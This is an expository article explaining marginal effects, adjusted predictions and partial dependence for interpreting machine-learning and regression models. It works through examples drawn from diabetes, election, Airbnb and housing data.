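# Adjusted predictions, partial dependence and marginal effects in machine-learning models

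## Marginal effects and why machine-learning models strain them

Marginal effects, adjusted predictions and partial dependence summarise how a model's prediction responds to one of its inputs. Machine-learning practitioners call these inputs features, and statisticians call them predictors, regressors or covariates. A model of diabetes risk might take age, body weight and blood pressure as features. Training fits the model to past data, with one row per patient, and produces a prediction function f that turns any row of feature values into a prediction. A summary of f describes the model, and it describes patients only as far as the model represents them accurately.

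Write x for the feature of interest, the one whose effect the analyst wants to summarise, and z for all the other features in the row. The prediction is then f(x, z). In a linear regression with one other feature,

f(x, z) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z,

and raising x by one unit changes the prediction by b₁, whatever the values of x and z. The coefficient is the complete answer, so analysts got used to reading effects straight off a table of coefficients.

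The habit fails once a product term b₃xz is added to the same regression, because a one-unit increase in x then changes the prediction by b₁ + b₃z, which differs from row to row. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The habit also fails for logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, even without a product term. Logistic regression passes the linear formula through an S-shaped curve to obtain a probability p, and its coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). *Conceptual framework*, a chapter in the online book for the statistical software package marginaleffects, says that for most people this is "a very difficult scale to reason about".

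Another chapter of the marginaleffects book, *Slopes*, works through a model with one feature X, an intercept of −1 and a coefficient of 0.5. The slope of the predicted probability is 0.014 at X = −5, 0.098 at X = 0 and 0.009 at X = 10. The largest of these slopes is about eleven times the smallest, even though the coefficient is the same.

A random forest has no coefficient for age. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts rows into groups by a sequence of yes-or-no questions ("is age above 50?") and assigns the same prediction to every row in a final group. A neural network has many coefficients, but no single one captures the effect of age. For such models, the analyst has to work from f directly, by feeding it rows and examining the predictions.

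### Two definitions

A marginal effect is the response of the prediction to a change in x with z held fixed. The more common definition is the derivative,

∂f/∂x = limit, as h goes to 0, of [f(x + h, z) − f(x, z)] / h,

which is the slope of the prediction function at one point. The other definition is the forward difference,

f(x + h, z) − f(x, z),

for a step h of the analyst's choosing. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, call this the forward marginal effect and argue that machine learning should prefer it. There is no division by h, so the result is a change in the prediction, whereas the derivative is a rate of change per unit of x.

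The forward version is easy to carry out by hand. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, a preprint of the same work, using a Boston district from a housing dataset that averages 6.54 rooms per dwelling. They copy the district's row, change 6.54 to 7.54, leave the other features alone and run the model on both rows. The difference between the two predicted house values is the forward marginal effect of one extra room for that district.

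A prediction has no derivative with respect to a categorical feature such as blood group, because a category can't be increased by a small amount. The usual practice is to set the row to a reference category, then to another category, and take the difference between the two predictions. Scholbeck and colleagues instead start from the row's observed category and switch it to a chosen one. This matches the treatment of numeric features, which also starts from the observed value and then changes it.

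### From one row to one number

Each row of the dataset has its own marginal effect, and analysts have three standard ways to summarize these effects as a single number. In the table, i indexes the n rows, x̄ and z̄ are the sample means, and a and b are values the analyst picks.

| Summary | As a difference | As a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Average marginal effect | (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)] | (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f/∂x at (xᵢ, zᵢ) |
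| Effect at the means | f(x̄ + h, z̄) − f(x̄, z̄) | ∂f/∂x at (x̄, z̄) |
| Effect at representative values | f(a + h, b) − f(a, b) | ∂f/∂x at (a, b) |

The average marginal effect is arguably the best replacement for the regression coefficient. Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*, define it as the expected value of ∂f/∂x over the population, where f is the true mean outcome given the feature x and the other features z. They point out that if f has the form θx + g(z), the average is exactly θ, however complicated g is. When x interacts with other features, there is no single θ, but the average still exists.

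The three summaries can differ widely. Suppose a logistic curve has intercept −1 and coefficient 0.5, and the dataset has three rows, at X = −5, 0 and 10. The average of the slopes at these rows is 0.040. The slope at the mean of X, 1.67, is 0.124, about three times the average, because the mean is close to the steepest part of the curve. The largest slope at any of the three rows is 0.098, at X = 0.

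The same thing happens with real data. The *Slopes* chapter of marginaleffects uses a study in which people could travel to a centre to learn the result of an HIV test, some of them with a cash incentive. A logistic regression with interactions predicts attendance from the incentive and the distance to the centre. For a person with an incentive who lives one unit of distance away, the slope with respect to distance is −0.069, or about 6.9 percentage points less likely to attend per unit. For a person with the average or most common value of every predictor (the effect at the means), it is −0.024. Averaged over all participants, it is −0.052. The 95% confidence interval for the effect at the means includes zero (−0.051 to 0.003), but the interval for the average effect does not (−0.070 to −0.034). An analyst who tested only the effect at the means could conclude that there was no good evidence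 of an effect of distance.

The effect at the means needs only one row, which was an advantage when computing power was scarce. It is harder to defend now, because the average person may not exist and, on a strongly curved function, the slope at one central point can be a poor guide to the slopes elsewhere. *NIMO* (2025), which proposes a neural-network model with a built-in linear part, reports the effect at the means for its own model but warns that this number may miss a feature's true relevance when the function is highly nonlinear. Effects at representative values are safer in that the analyst has to state which case the number describes. With the average marginal effect, positive and negative effects can cancel.

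### The word "marginal"

Much of the confusion in this area is about vocabulary. The "marginal" in "marginal effect" comes from economics, where it means additional. Heiss (2022), in *Marginalia*, illustrates this with a person whose happiness from eating x cookies is u = −0.5x² + 5x. Total utility is the height of this curve, and marginal utility is its slope, 5 − x, which falls to zero at five cookies and is negative after that.

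In statistics, "marginal" usually means averaged over a distribution. In a table of age by sex, for example, the marginal distribution of age is the totals in the table's margin, summed over sex. SciMinds, a University of California San Diego teaching site, uses "marginal effects" in this sense for models of grouped data, such as pupils in classrooms. A marginal effect describes what happens on average across all classrooms, while a conditional effect describes a particular classroom.

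"Marginal" can refer to a derivative or an integral, according to the documentation for marginaleffects, so the word has two opposite meanings. An average marginal effect involves both. The title of a post to the mailing list of the Python library statsmodels uses the word in both senses: *Our discrete Margins implement marginal marginal effects (marginal is twice)*.

Software also uses the term inconsistently. According to the same marginaleffects documentation, many R packages that advertise marginal effects instead compute adjusted predictions (predictions at chosen feature values) or differences between those predictions. Readers of a published "marginal effect" therefore need to know which quantity the program returned.

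### Reading a slope as a one-unit change

People usually want to know how much the prediction changes if x goes up by one, and they read the derivative as the answer. This is correct on a straight line, but on a curve the derivative gives the change along the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at the starting point, and the curve bends away from that line as x increases.

Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a curved prediction function and a starting point of x = 0.5. The slope of the tangent at that point is the derivative. The slope of the secant, a straight line through the curve at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, is the forward difference for a step of one. At x = 1.5, the gap between the tangent and the prediction function is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. They note that interpreting a derivative requires a step size, even though computing it does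 not.

It is easy to mistake a slope for the effect of adding one unit. Heiss, for example, says that a second cookie brings 4 extra happiness points because the marginal utility at one cookie is 4. But the utility function gives 4.5 points for one cookie and 8 for two, a gain of 3.5. At five cookies the slope is zero, yet a sixth cookie lowers utility by half a point. These errors are small because the curve bends gently, but a trained model's prediction curve may bend more sharply.

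Derivatives of trained models can also be unreliable when the models are smooth, because training rewards accurate predictions, and a function can predict accurately while having terrible slopes. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to any prediction function changes no prediction by more than 0.01, so the model's accuracy hardly changes, but the derivative can change by as much as 10. A forward difference can change by at most 0.02. Klyne and Shah make the general point that methods with good prediction error can produce arbitrarily bad estimates of the derivative.

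Forward differences lose something too. They give the exact change between two points and no information about the path in between. Going from four cookies to six leaves utility at 12, so the forward difference is zero, although utility rose to 12.5 on the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore propose a companion number, the non-linearity measure:

1 − (squared gap between f and the secant) / (squared gap between f and its own mean),

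with both gaps added up along the step. A value of 1 means that f is a straight line over the step, so that half the step brings half the change. A negative value means that a flat line at the mean prediction would fit better than the secant. For the second cookie the measure is 0.99, and the straight-line reading is fine. For the step from four to six it is −5.

### Trees and forests

On a curve, a derivative is roughly informative near the starting point, even when read carelessly. On a decision tree it is useless, because the tree's prediction is flat within each group of rows and jumps wherever the tree splits. The derivative is zero on the flat stretches and does not exist at the jumps. Random forests average many trees and gradient-boosted models add up many small ones, so they have the same problem, with more and smaller steps.

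In an example from Scholbeck and colleagues, a tree learns a U-shaped relationship between one feature and the outcome. At x = −2.5 the true curve is falling steeply, but the tree's prediction is locally constant, so its derivative is zero. Increasing x by one, to −1.5, crosses a split and lowers the prediction, so the forward difference is negative, which matches the direction of the true curve.

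Software often hides the problem because it seldom computes derivatives by algebra. Instead, it moves x by a small step h in each direction and divides the change in the prediction by the distance between the two points. *Generalized Kernel Regularized Least Squares* (2022), which describes a regression method and its software, gives a typical default for h: the square root of the computer's rounding precision, multiplied by the absolute value of x if that exceeds one. For a patient aged 50, in double-precision arithmetic, h is about 24 seconds of age. Suppose a tree splits at 50 and predicts a risk 0.04 higher above the split. Nearly every patient gets a derivative of zero, but a patient whose recorded age is within 24 seconds of the split gets a derivative of about 27,000 per year, even though the predicted risk changes by only 0.04.

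Using a step of practical size instead of a derivative fixes much of this. If 2% of patients are within a year below the split, a one-year step moves them across it, and the average effect is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008. If 10% are within five years, a five-year step gives an average effect of 0.004, which is again 0.0008 per year. The average is a sensible rate even though every individual derivative is zero. The effect for a single patient can still depend heavily on the step size. A 47-year-old's prediction doesn't change with one more year but rises by the full 0.04 with five.

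The other remedy is to smooth the fitted function before differentiating it. Klyne and Shah train a forest or boosted trees as usual, then smooth the predictions with a kernel, which takes a weighted average over nearby values of x. They show that under mild conditions the derivative of the smoothed function converges to that of the true relationship as data accumulate, without slowing the convergence of the predictions. This estimates the slope in the population, but it doesn't describe the behaviour of the forest someone is actually using. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) takes finite differences directly on a forest's predictions, with a fixed step, as part of a method for improving forests. Its construction matches the theory when the forest is smooth and the step is small. These conditions conflict because a forest's predictions are piecewise constant, so a small enough step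 gives a difference of zero almost everywhere.

### Choosing the step

Using differences requires choosing h, which can change even the sign of the effect. Starting from four cookies, one more raises utility by 0.5, two more leave it unchanged and three more lower it by 1.5. Each result is correct for its value of h. *Why FMEs?*, the R-universe introduction to the R package fmeffects, warns that h can strongly affect both individual and average effects in random forests and boosted trees.

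This h serves a different purpose from the tiny h in a numerical derivative, which programmers choose to keep errors small, regardless of what a doctor or an economist wants to know. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), for instance, uses a default step of one hundredth of a standard deviation to measure how fast an average marginal effect changes with a second feature. This default balances the error from too large a step against the rounding error from too small a one.

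The best way to choose an interpretable step size h is to base it on the question being asked. If a doctor is considering advising a patient to lose five kilograms, h should be −5. If the question doesn't imply a number, a natural unit often works, such as a kilogram of body weight or a thousand dollars of monthly income. The step has to match the units in the data file, since a step of 1 in a column recorded in grams is one gram. For features with no meaningful unit, such as many psychological scores, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest using the feature's spread, such as one standard deviation or a percentage of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). Using the standard deviation makes features easier to compare, but the result then depends on the sample, because one standard deviation is a larger step in a more varied population. Larger steps are also more likely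 to reach values where the model has seen few or no examples. A published forward effect is almost impossible to interpret without its step size.

Both alternatives to the marginal effect set the feature to chosen values instead of changing it slightly from its observed value in each row. Differences in adjusted predictions compare the predictions at two chosen values. Partial dependence gives every row the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this over a range of values to draw a curve.

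## Adjusted predictions and the differences between them

An adjusted prediction is a model's prediction after the analyst has set one or more features to chosen values. If the analyst sets the feature of interest x to a, the other features z also need values, and there are three common ways to supply them. In the table, a and b are two values of x, z̄ stands for the sample means of the other features, c for values the analyst picks for them, and zᵢ for their values in row i of the dataset.

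| Form | Adjusted prediction at x = a | Difference between b and a |
|---|---|---|
| At the means | f(a, z̄) | f(b, z̄) − f(a, z̄) |
| At representative values | f(a, c) | f(b, c) − f(a, c) |
| Averaged over the data | (1/n) Σᵢ f(a, zᵢ) | (1/n) Σᵢ [f(b, zᵢ) − f(a, zᵢ)] |

The first two forms need only one row per prediction. For the third, the analyst sets x to a in all n rows, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model on every row and averages the predictions.

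Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, works through an example with 10,335 people from an old US health survey. A logistic regression predicts whether a person has diabetes from age, sex and whether the person is black. The coefficient on age is 0.059 in log-odds. The adjusted predictions, with sex and race at their means, are much easier to read:

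| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.63% | 1.14% | 2.04% | 3.64% | 6.41% | 11.04% |

The difference between ages 20 and 70 is 10.4 percentage points. (The survey compares people of different ages at one time, so this is not a forecast of anyone's next fifty years.)

Extrapolating from the derivative gives very different results. The slope of a logistic curve is the coefficient times p(1 − p), so at age 20 it is 0.0595 × 0.0063 × 0.9937, or about 0.037 percentage points per year. Over 50 years that comes to 1.9 points, less than a fifth of the difference between the two predictions. The slope at age 70 is 0.58 points per year, which would come to 29 points over 50 years. Both slopes are correct at their respective ages, but the curve steepens, rising by 0.5 points between ages 20 and 30 and by 4.6 points between 60 and 70.

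### Standardised death rates

The third form is much older than regression software. Suppose that in each of two towns, 1% of people under 60 and 5% of people over 60 die each year. If half of the people in the first town and a tenth of those in the second are over 60, the overall death rates are 3% and 1.4%. The second town's rate is lower only because its people are younger.

Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the remedy back to the 18th century and describe an early dispute about it. In December 1843 Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that it compare districts by the average age at which people died. A month later the actuary Neison replied that no two districts have the same mix of ages. He calculated what a district's average would have been with the age mix of London. Statisticians now call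 this direct standardisation. For death rates the formula is

standardised rate = Σₖ sₖ αₖ,

where αₖ is the district's death rate in age group k and sₖ is that group's share of a standard population. Replacing the death rates with a model's predictions, and the standard population with the rows of the dataset, gives the adjusted prediction averaged over the data.

*Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* credits Lane and Nelder with the distinction between a conditional method, which fixes the other features at a standard value such as the mean, and a marginal method, which averages predictions over all observations. *Using marginal standardisation to estimate relative risk without dichotomising continuous outcomes* (2019) gives each person a weight, which is 1/n if the target is the study population; other weights represent other populations.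 *Development of a prototype for high-frequency mental health surveillance in Germany* (2023) standardises its survey estimates to the German census mix of age, sex and education, so that a change over time doesn't merely reflect who answered that week. Old estimates therefore change whenever the standard population does.

The same calculation goes by several names, including predictive margins, marginal standardisation and recycled predictions. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* (2022) describes how it is used in clinical trials. Analysts predict the outcome for all participants as if they had received the treatment, predict it again as if none had, and compare the two sets of predictions.

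An adjustment accounts only for the features included in the calculation. Keiding and Clayton give a 19th-century example from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who compared 341 deaths among Danish doctors with the number expected from the death rates of other men of the same age. National rates gave 301 expected deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors tended to live in places where people died younger, and using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside raised the expected number to 392, which made medicine look fairly healthy.

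### The average person and the average over people

Williams assigns both the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old the means of two features that take only the values 0 and 1. Each is therefore 0.525 female and 0.105 black, which no real person can be. A logistic regression can still use 0.525 because it multiplies the value by a coefficient. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 would send this "average" person down the female branch, but would have used the male branch if the sample had been 49% female.

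Even where the average case makes sense, its prediction can be far from the average prediction. With age, sex and race at their means, Williams's model predicts a diabetes risk of 3.2%, but its predictions average 4.8%, which is also the share of the sample with diabetes. At low probabilities the logistic curve bends upwards, so people at high risk raise the average by more than people at low risk reduce it. The curve also affects differences between predictions. The predicted risk is 2.9 percentage points higher for a black person than for a non-black person with age and sex at their means, and 4.0 points higher when averaged over the data.

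Using the most common category instead of a fraction may not help much, as an example in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python* (Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss, 2024) shows. A logistic regression covering 166 countries predicts whether public officials are impartial, using the continent, whether the country is a democracy, and an index of how equally resources are distributed. The typical case, an African democracy with an index of 59.4, has a predicted probability of 97.9%, while the average predicted probability over the 166 countries is 69.3%.

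Hanmer and Kalkan (2013), in *Behind the Curve*, reviewed articles with yes-or-no, categorical or count outcomes in the 2006 issues of three leading political science journals. They found that 68% of these articles reported predictions for an average case and 1% averaged predictions over the observed cases. They argue that averaging over the observed cases should be the more common practice, because researchers form theories about populations and collect samples to represent them. An average case describes only one narrow group, such as 48-year-old white women who are politically independent and earn $40,000 to $45,000.

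Their example is a model of votes for George W. Bush or John Kerry in 2004. The average case is a moderate, independent white woman of 48 with an associate degree, and no respondent in the survey matches that description. Her predicted probability of voting for Bush is 60%. The average prediction over all respondents is 51%, the same as Bush's actual share of the vote. The effects differ even more. Changing a person's view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" moves the prediction by 17 percentage points for the average case, but by only 4 points when averaged over respondents.

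The match with the election result mostly confirms that the survey was representative, because the average prediction of a model like this one nearly reproduces the share of Bush voters in its training data. The gap between 17 points and 4 is more important, since a reader who used the wrong figure to describe the electorate would be off by a factor of about four.

The effect for the average case can be larger or smaller than the average effect. In the diabetes model, where most probabilities are low, it is smaller. Hanmer and Kalkan point out that in count models that use an exponential curve, the average case always understates the average effect. An analyst therefore can't treat predictions at the means as a cautious lower bound without checking the shape of the curve.

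Hanmer and Kalkan also simulated 1,000 datasets with three features and a known relationship. The derivative effect of the second feature was 0.400 with the features at their means and 0.230 averaged over the observations. Both are correct, but they measure different things. When the first feature, which was unrelated to the others, was left out of the model, the effect at the means fell by 0.097, while the average effect changed by only 0.001. Leaving out an unrelated feature shrinks the coefficients in this kind of model, but it barely changes the average effect because that effect already averages over the missing feature. But when the second and third features had a correlation of 0.8, leaving out the third biased the average effect of the second by 0.082 and its effect at the means by 0.136.

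Muller and MacLehose (2014, *International Journal of Epidemiology*) similarly recommend averaging over the data for inference about an overall population, and advise against prediction at the means when the features to adjust for are binary.

Averaging also has critics. Williams reports that some researchers see no improvement in treating men as though they were women and women as though they were men, although the alternative, a person who is 0.525 female, is hardly more realistic. The objection is stronger when the change itself is implausible. Hanmer and Kalkan warn against comparing the extremes of a feature by habit, since very few people move from strong Democrat to strong Republican. They suggest using a smaller change, averaging over only those people for whom the change is realistic, or giving more weight to realistic cases. Becker (2018), in *Behind the Curve and Beyond*, builds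 on their approach by refining how to choose these counterfactual values.

Williams often prefers representative values, because a single average can hide large variation. The difference between black and non-black people averages 4.0 points, but it is 0.6 points at age 20 and 8.8 points at age 70. These age-specific figures combine two of the forms, since Williams fixes age and averages over everything else. This combination is probably the most useful when one other feature matters a lot.

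### Features computed from other features

Changing one feature can create an impossible row of data if another feature is calculated from it and isn't updated. Williams adds age squared to the diabetes model so that the effect of age can change with age, then computes the predicted risk at 70. An older command in the statistical program Stata sets age to 70 but leaves age squared at its sample mean of 2,559, although 70² is 4,900. The resulting predicted risk is 37.3%, compared with 10.3% when age squared is set correctly.

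Age squared has a coefficient of −0.0007031 and is 2,341 too low, so the log-odds are too high by 0.0007031 × 2,341 = 1.65. This error multiplies the odds by about 5.2.

Williams finds the same problem when 0/1 columns for age groups replace age in years. The old command puts a 1 in the column for "70 and over" and leaves the other columns at their means, so the imaginary person is 70 or over and also 28% in their sixties. The predicted risk is 32.1% instead of 11.1%. In a model with the product of sex and age, the average man gets a risk of 1.5% instead of 2.5%, because the command leaves the product at its mean of 25 when it should be zero. An interaction term also has no marginal effect of its own, because it can't change unless one of its components does.

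Stata's newer margins command avoids these errors if the analyst writes the square or the product into the model formula. If the analyst instead supplies age squared as a precomputed column, margins produces the same error as the old command. Prediction at the means can have this problem even when the analyst changes no feature. In Hanmer and Kalkan's survey, the mean age is 47, but the mean of age squared is 2,528, about the square of 50, so the prediction uses two different ages for the same respondent. Nearly a fifth of the average-case articles they reviewed reported setting every feature to its mean even when the model contained squares or 0/1 features.

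Averaging over the data does not remove the error. If the analyst sets a 30-year-old's age to 70 but leaves age squared at 900, the log-odds are too high by 2.8, a larger error than the one at the means.

Machine-learning datasets contain many columns like these, called engineered features, including ratios, logarithms and running averages of past values. Suppose a model uses both body weight and body-mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient who weighs 80 kg and is 1.75 m tall has an index of 26.1. At 75 kg it would be 24.5. If the analyst changes only the weight column, a tree that splits on an index of 25 returns the same prediction, and losing five kilograms appears to have no effect. In a logistic regression, someone might see the index in the table of coefficients and notice that it had not been updated, but a boosted-tree model has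 no such table, and the wrong answer looks plausible.

The remedy is to define f as the entire process from the original columns to the prediction, change the original column, and let the software recompute everything that depends on it. An example in the *Machine learning* chapter of marginaleffects does this for categories. Its fitted workflow includes the step that turns each category into 0/1 columns, so when the analyst changes a listing's type in the original data, those columns update too. The workflow updates only the columns it creates, so a ratio calculated beforehand in a spreadsheet keeps its old value.

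### Groups as observed, and everyone set to a value

That chapter uses 52,717 Airbnb listings in London and a boosted-tree model that predicts the price in pounds. Among listings held out of training, the average prediction is £136.2 for entire homes and £50.2 for private rooms. These averages use each listing's features as observed, so the £86 gap reflects the type of listing together with everything else that tends to differ between homes and rooms.

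The chapter's next example gives every listing two more bedrooms and keeps its other features the same. The predicted price rises by £23.3 on average. This is a counterfactual comparison, which compares predictions for the same rows with different values of a feature. The £86 concerns the type of listing rather than bedrooms, so the two numbers estimate different quantities.

The two calculations can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a model prices a listing at 40, plus 30 if it is an entire home, plus 20 per bedroom. The data contain two private rooms in one-bedroom flats and two entire homes with three bedrooms each. The average prediction is 60 for the private rooms and 130 for the entire homes, a gap of 70. If the analyst sets all four listings to "private room" and then all four to "entire home", the averages are 80 and 110, a gap of 30. The other 40 in the first gap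 comes from the entire homes' two extra bedrooms. In symbols, the first calculation averages f(a, zᵢ) over only the rows where xᵢ = a, and the second averages it over all rows.

Arel-Bundock and colleagues' model of impartial officials includes both calculations for one feature, whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy. The average prediction is 95.6% for actual democracies and 38.2% for actual autocracies, a gap of 57.4 percentage points. Setting all 166 countries to democracy and then to autocracy gives a difference of 38.3 points. The remaining third of the first gap comes from the other features, since democracies are also more equal and more common on some continents.

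*Long‐Term Limiting Illness in the United Kingdom* (2025) gives the same reason for setting everyone to each occupational class in turn. Managers and manual workers also differ in age, sex, education and housing, so comparing the averages within each class can't isolate the part of the difference attributable to occupation.

Averages as observed are still the right choice for some purposes, such as finding out what a credit model predicts for two groups of applicants. The average is then taken over the predictions for the actual applicants in each group. For a numeric feature, plotting these averages gives a conditional-average curve, which mixes in the effects of correlated features, as the £86 does.

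The marginaleffects package for R and Python works with more than 100 classes of models and has three main functions, for predictions, comparisons and slopes. Two of its calculations are easy to confuse. The "by" argument averages predictions within groups as observed, while the "variables" argument of the comparison function changes the feature and predicts again. The guidance for marginaleffects is to choose the quantity, the feature values at which to compute it and the averaging method before running anything. The rows that supply those values are called a grid. A counterfactual grid contains one full copy of the dataset for each value the analyst chooses, so two values and a ten-row dataset give a grid of twenty rows.

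Holding everything else fixed isn't always better, either. The Airbnb data have separate columns for bedrooms and beds, so changing only the number of bedrooms can turn a one-bedroom flat with one bed into a three-bedroom flat with one bed, which few listings are. *Getting predictions when estimating direct vs total effects* (2026) notes that predictions become very sensitive to the choice of grid when one feature influences another.

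### Differences as forward marginal effects

For a single row, the difference between two adjusted predictions is f(b, z) − f(a, z). If h = b − a, this equals f(a + h, z) − f(a, z), the forward marginal effect for a row that starts at a. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore treat "difference in adjusted predictions" and "discrete change" as other names for a forward marginal effect, which is not divided by the step h. The £23.3 for two extra bedrooms is an average forward marginal effect with a step of 2, although the chapter doesn't use that term.

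In practice, "forward marginal effect" still suggests starting from each row's observed value, while "difference in adjusted predictions" suggests starting from one value chosen for everybody. The results can differ considerably. In the diabetes model, with sex and race at their means, ten more years of age add 0.5 percentage points to a 20-year-old's risk and 4.6 to a 60-year-old's, an average of 2.6. Setting both people's ages to 40 and then to 50 adds 1.6 points for each.

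Starting from each person's observed value works well for small changes that people could actually make. It works badly for wide contrasts, since adding fifty years would take a 60-year-old to 110. Using chosen values instead, we can compare ages 20 and 70 for everyone, but many of the predictions will then be for people at ages far from their own.

With a categorical feature, the starting point affects whose predictions can change. Of Williams's 10,335 people, 1,086 are black. Williams sets everyone to non-black and then to black, so each person contributes a difference to the 4.0-point average. Scholbeck and colleagues' definition starts from the observed category, so switching to "black" changes nothing for those 1,086 people. Their zero differences move the average towards zero regardless of the model.

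A forward marginal effect gives only the change in risk, here 10.4 percentage points between ages 20 and 70. The two adjusted predictions also give the levels, 0.6% and 11.0%, which distinguish this rise from one between 45% and 55.4%. The reader can then calculate the ratio of the two risks, about 17.5.

Ratios need more care than differences when there are many rows. Suppose one person's risk goes from 1% to 2% and another's from 40% to 50%. The average difference is 5.5 points, whether the analyst subtracts first or averages first. The individual ratios, 2 and 1.25, average 1.63, but the ratio of the average risks is 26/20.5, or 1.27. Arel-Bundock and colleagues say that averages of individual ratios rarely have a useful interpretation. *Marginal and conditional summary measures* (2025) warns of a related problem in medical research, where combining population-level and individual-level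 measures from different studies as if they were the same can bias the result.

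## Partial dependence: an average prediction drawn as a curve

Partial dependence is the adjusted prediction averaged over the data, calculated for a series of feature values and plotted as a curve. Friedman introduced it in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) to interpret gradient-boosted trees, the paper's main subject.

A function of one feature can be plotted as a line, and a function of two as a surface or a contour map, but a function of many features can't be drawn. With thirteen features, an analyst could fix twelve and plot the prediction against the thirteenth, but the shape of the line might depend on the values chosen for the other twelve. Friedman proposed averaging the prediction over the other features instead. He expected the resulting plots to provide helpful clues, though seldom a full description, and to work best when the model has only simple interactions.

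One of Friedman's examples used 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model predicted income from 13 other answers, such as age, education and occupation. Allowing interactions hardly improved the predictions, so he plotted a model without any. One curve or bar chart per feature fully describes a model without interactions.

### Definition and calculation

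The partial dependence of f on x, at the value a, is

PD(a) = E[f(a, z)],

where the expectation is over the distribution of z in the whole population, and not just among cases where x is close to a. The usual estimate is the average over the n rows of a dataset,

(1/n) Σᵢ f(a, zᵢ).

To calculate the curve:

1. Choose a grid of values for x.
2. Copy the dataset and overwrite the whole x column with the first grid value.
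3. Run the model on every row of the copy.
4. Average the predictions to get the height of the curve at that value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining grid value.

For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories and the result is a bar chart. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online book, shows such a chart for a model of daily bike rentals, with one average prediction for each of the four seasons.

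The calculation is short enough to do by hand for three houses and a small tree. The tree predicts a price of 100 for any house of up to 80 square metres. For larger houses, it predicts 200 with a garden and 150 without.

| House | Area | Garden | Prediction as observed | Area set to 70 | Area set to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | no | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 90 | no | 150 | 100 | 150 |
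| C | 120 | yes | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Average | | | 150 | 100 | 166.7 |

The partial dependence is 100 at an area of 70 and 166.7 at an area of 90. The derivative is zero at both points because a tree's prediction is constant between splits. An average of derivatives would therefore show no effect of area, even though the curve jumps by 66.7.

A grid of k values requires k × n predictions per feature, so 20 values and 10,000 rows take 200,000 predictions. This is quick for one feature of a small model, but the computing time grows with the number of features and rows. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, timed the calculation on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features. With five grid values per feature, it required about 938 million predictions and took 58.5 minutes in the Python library scikit-learn. For large datasets, Friedman suggested averaging over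 a subsample of the rows.

### The curves behind the average

Plotting f(a, zᵢ) against a for a single row gives that row's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing this curve for every row, with the average of the curves, the partial dependence, on top. Friedman had already suggested plotting the function for a few randomly selected rows to see how much their curves differ from the average.

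In the housing example, the curves for houses A and B both jump from 100 to 150 at 80 square metres, and the curve for house C jumps from 100 to 200. None of the houses has the average jump of 66.7.

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, works out the curves by algebra for a linear model with an interaction,

f(x₁, x₂) = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

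where x₁ has a mean of 10. The ICE curve for x₂ is a straight line whose slope depends on the row's value of x₁. If x₁ is 5, the line is flat at 205. If x₁ is 10, it is 210 + 0.5x₂, and if x₁ is 15, it is 215 + x₂. Averaging over all rows gives a partial dependence of 210 + 0.5x₂. Grömping shows that this result is the same however strongly the two features are correlated, since the formula involves only the mean of x₁.

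When x doesn't interact with any other feature, the ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. We can't tell from the partial dependence curve whether this is so, because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 simulated rows in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of x₂ when a third feature is positive and falls by 5 when it is negative. They trained a boosted-tree model on these data. Its partial dependence on x₂ was nearly flat, but the ICE plot had one group of rising curves and one of falling curves.

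### Models that add or multiply

Suppose the prediction is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on x and one that depends only on the other features:

f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z).

Then PD(a) = g(a) + E[h(z)]. The second term is the same for every a, so the curve is g shifted up or down by a constant. The difference between two points on the curve, PD(b) − PD(a), equals g(b) − g(a).

The Airbnb-style pricing formula from the previous section (40, plus 30 for an entire home, plus 20 per bedroom) is a model of this kind. Half of the four listings there are entire homes, so the partial dependence on bedrooms is 40 + 15 + 20 × bedrooms, which has the correct slope of 20.

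Friedman contrasts partial dependence with the conditional-average curve. For the same four listings, the conditional-average curve rises by 35 per bedroom because the larger listings are also entire homes. Friedman points out that conditional averages generally don't recover an additive part of the model unless the features are independent. Partial dependence does recover it, but it has to use combinations of features that may be far from anything in the training data, such as a three-bedroom flat let as a private room.

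The prediction can also be a product,

f(x, z) = g(x) × h(z).

In that case PD(a) = g(a) × E[h(z)], so the curve is g multiplied by a constant. For example, suppose a model predicts a flat's price as its area times a price per square metre, which is 2, 3 or 7 in three equally common districts. The average price per square metre is 4, so the partial dependence on area is 4a. The factor of 4 depends on the mix of districts, but doubling the area doubles the predicted price both in the model and on the curve.

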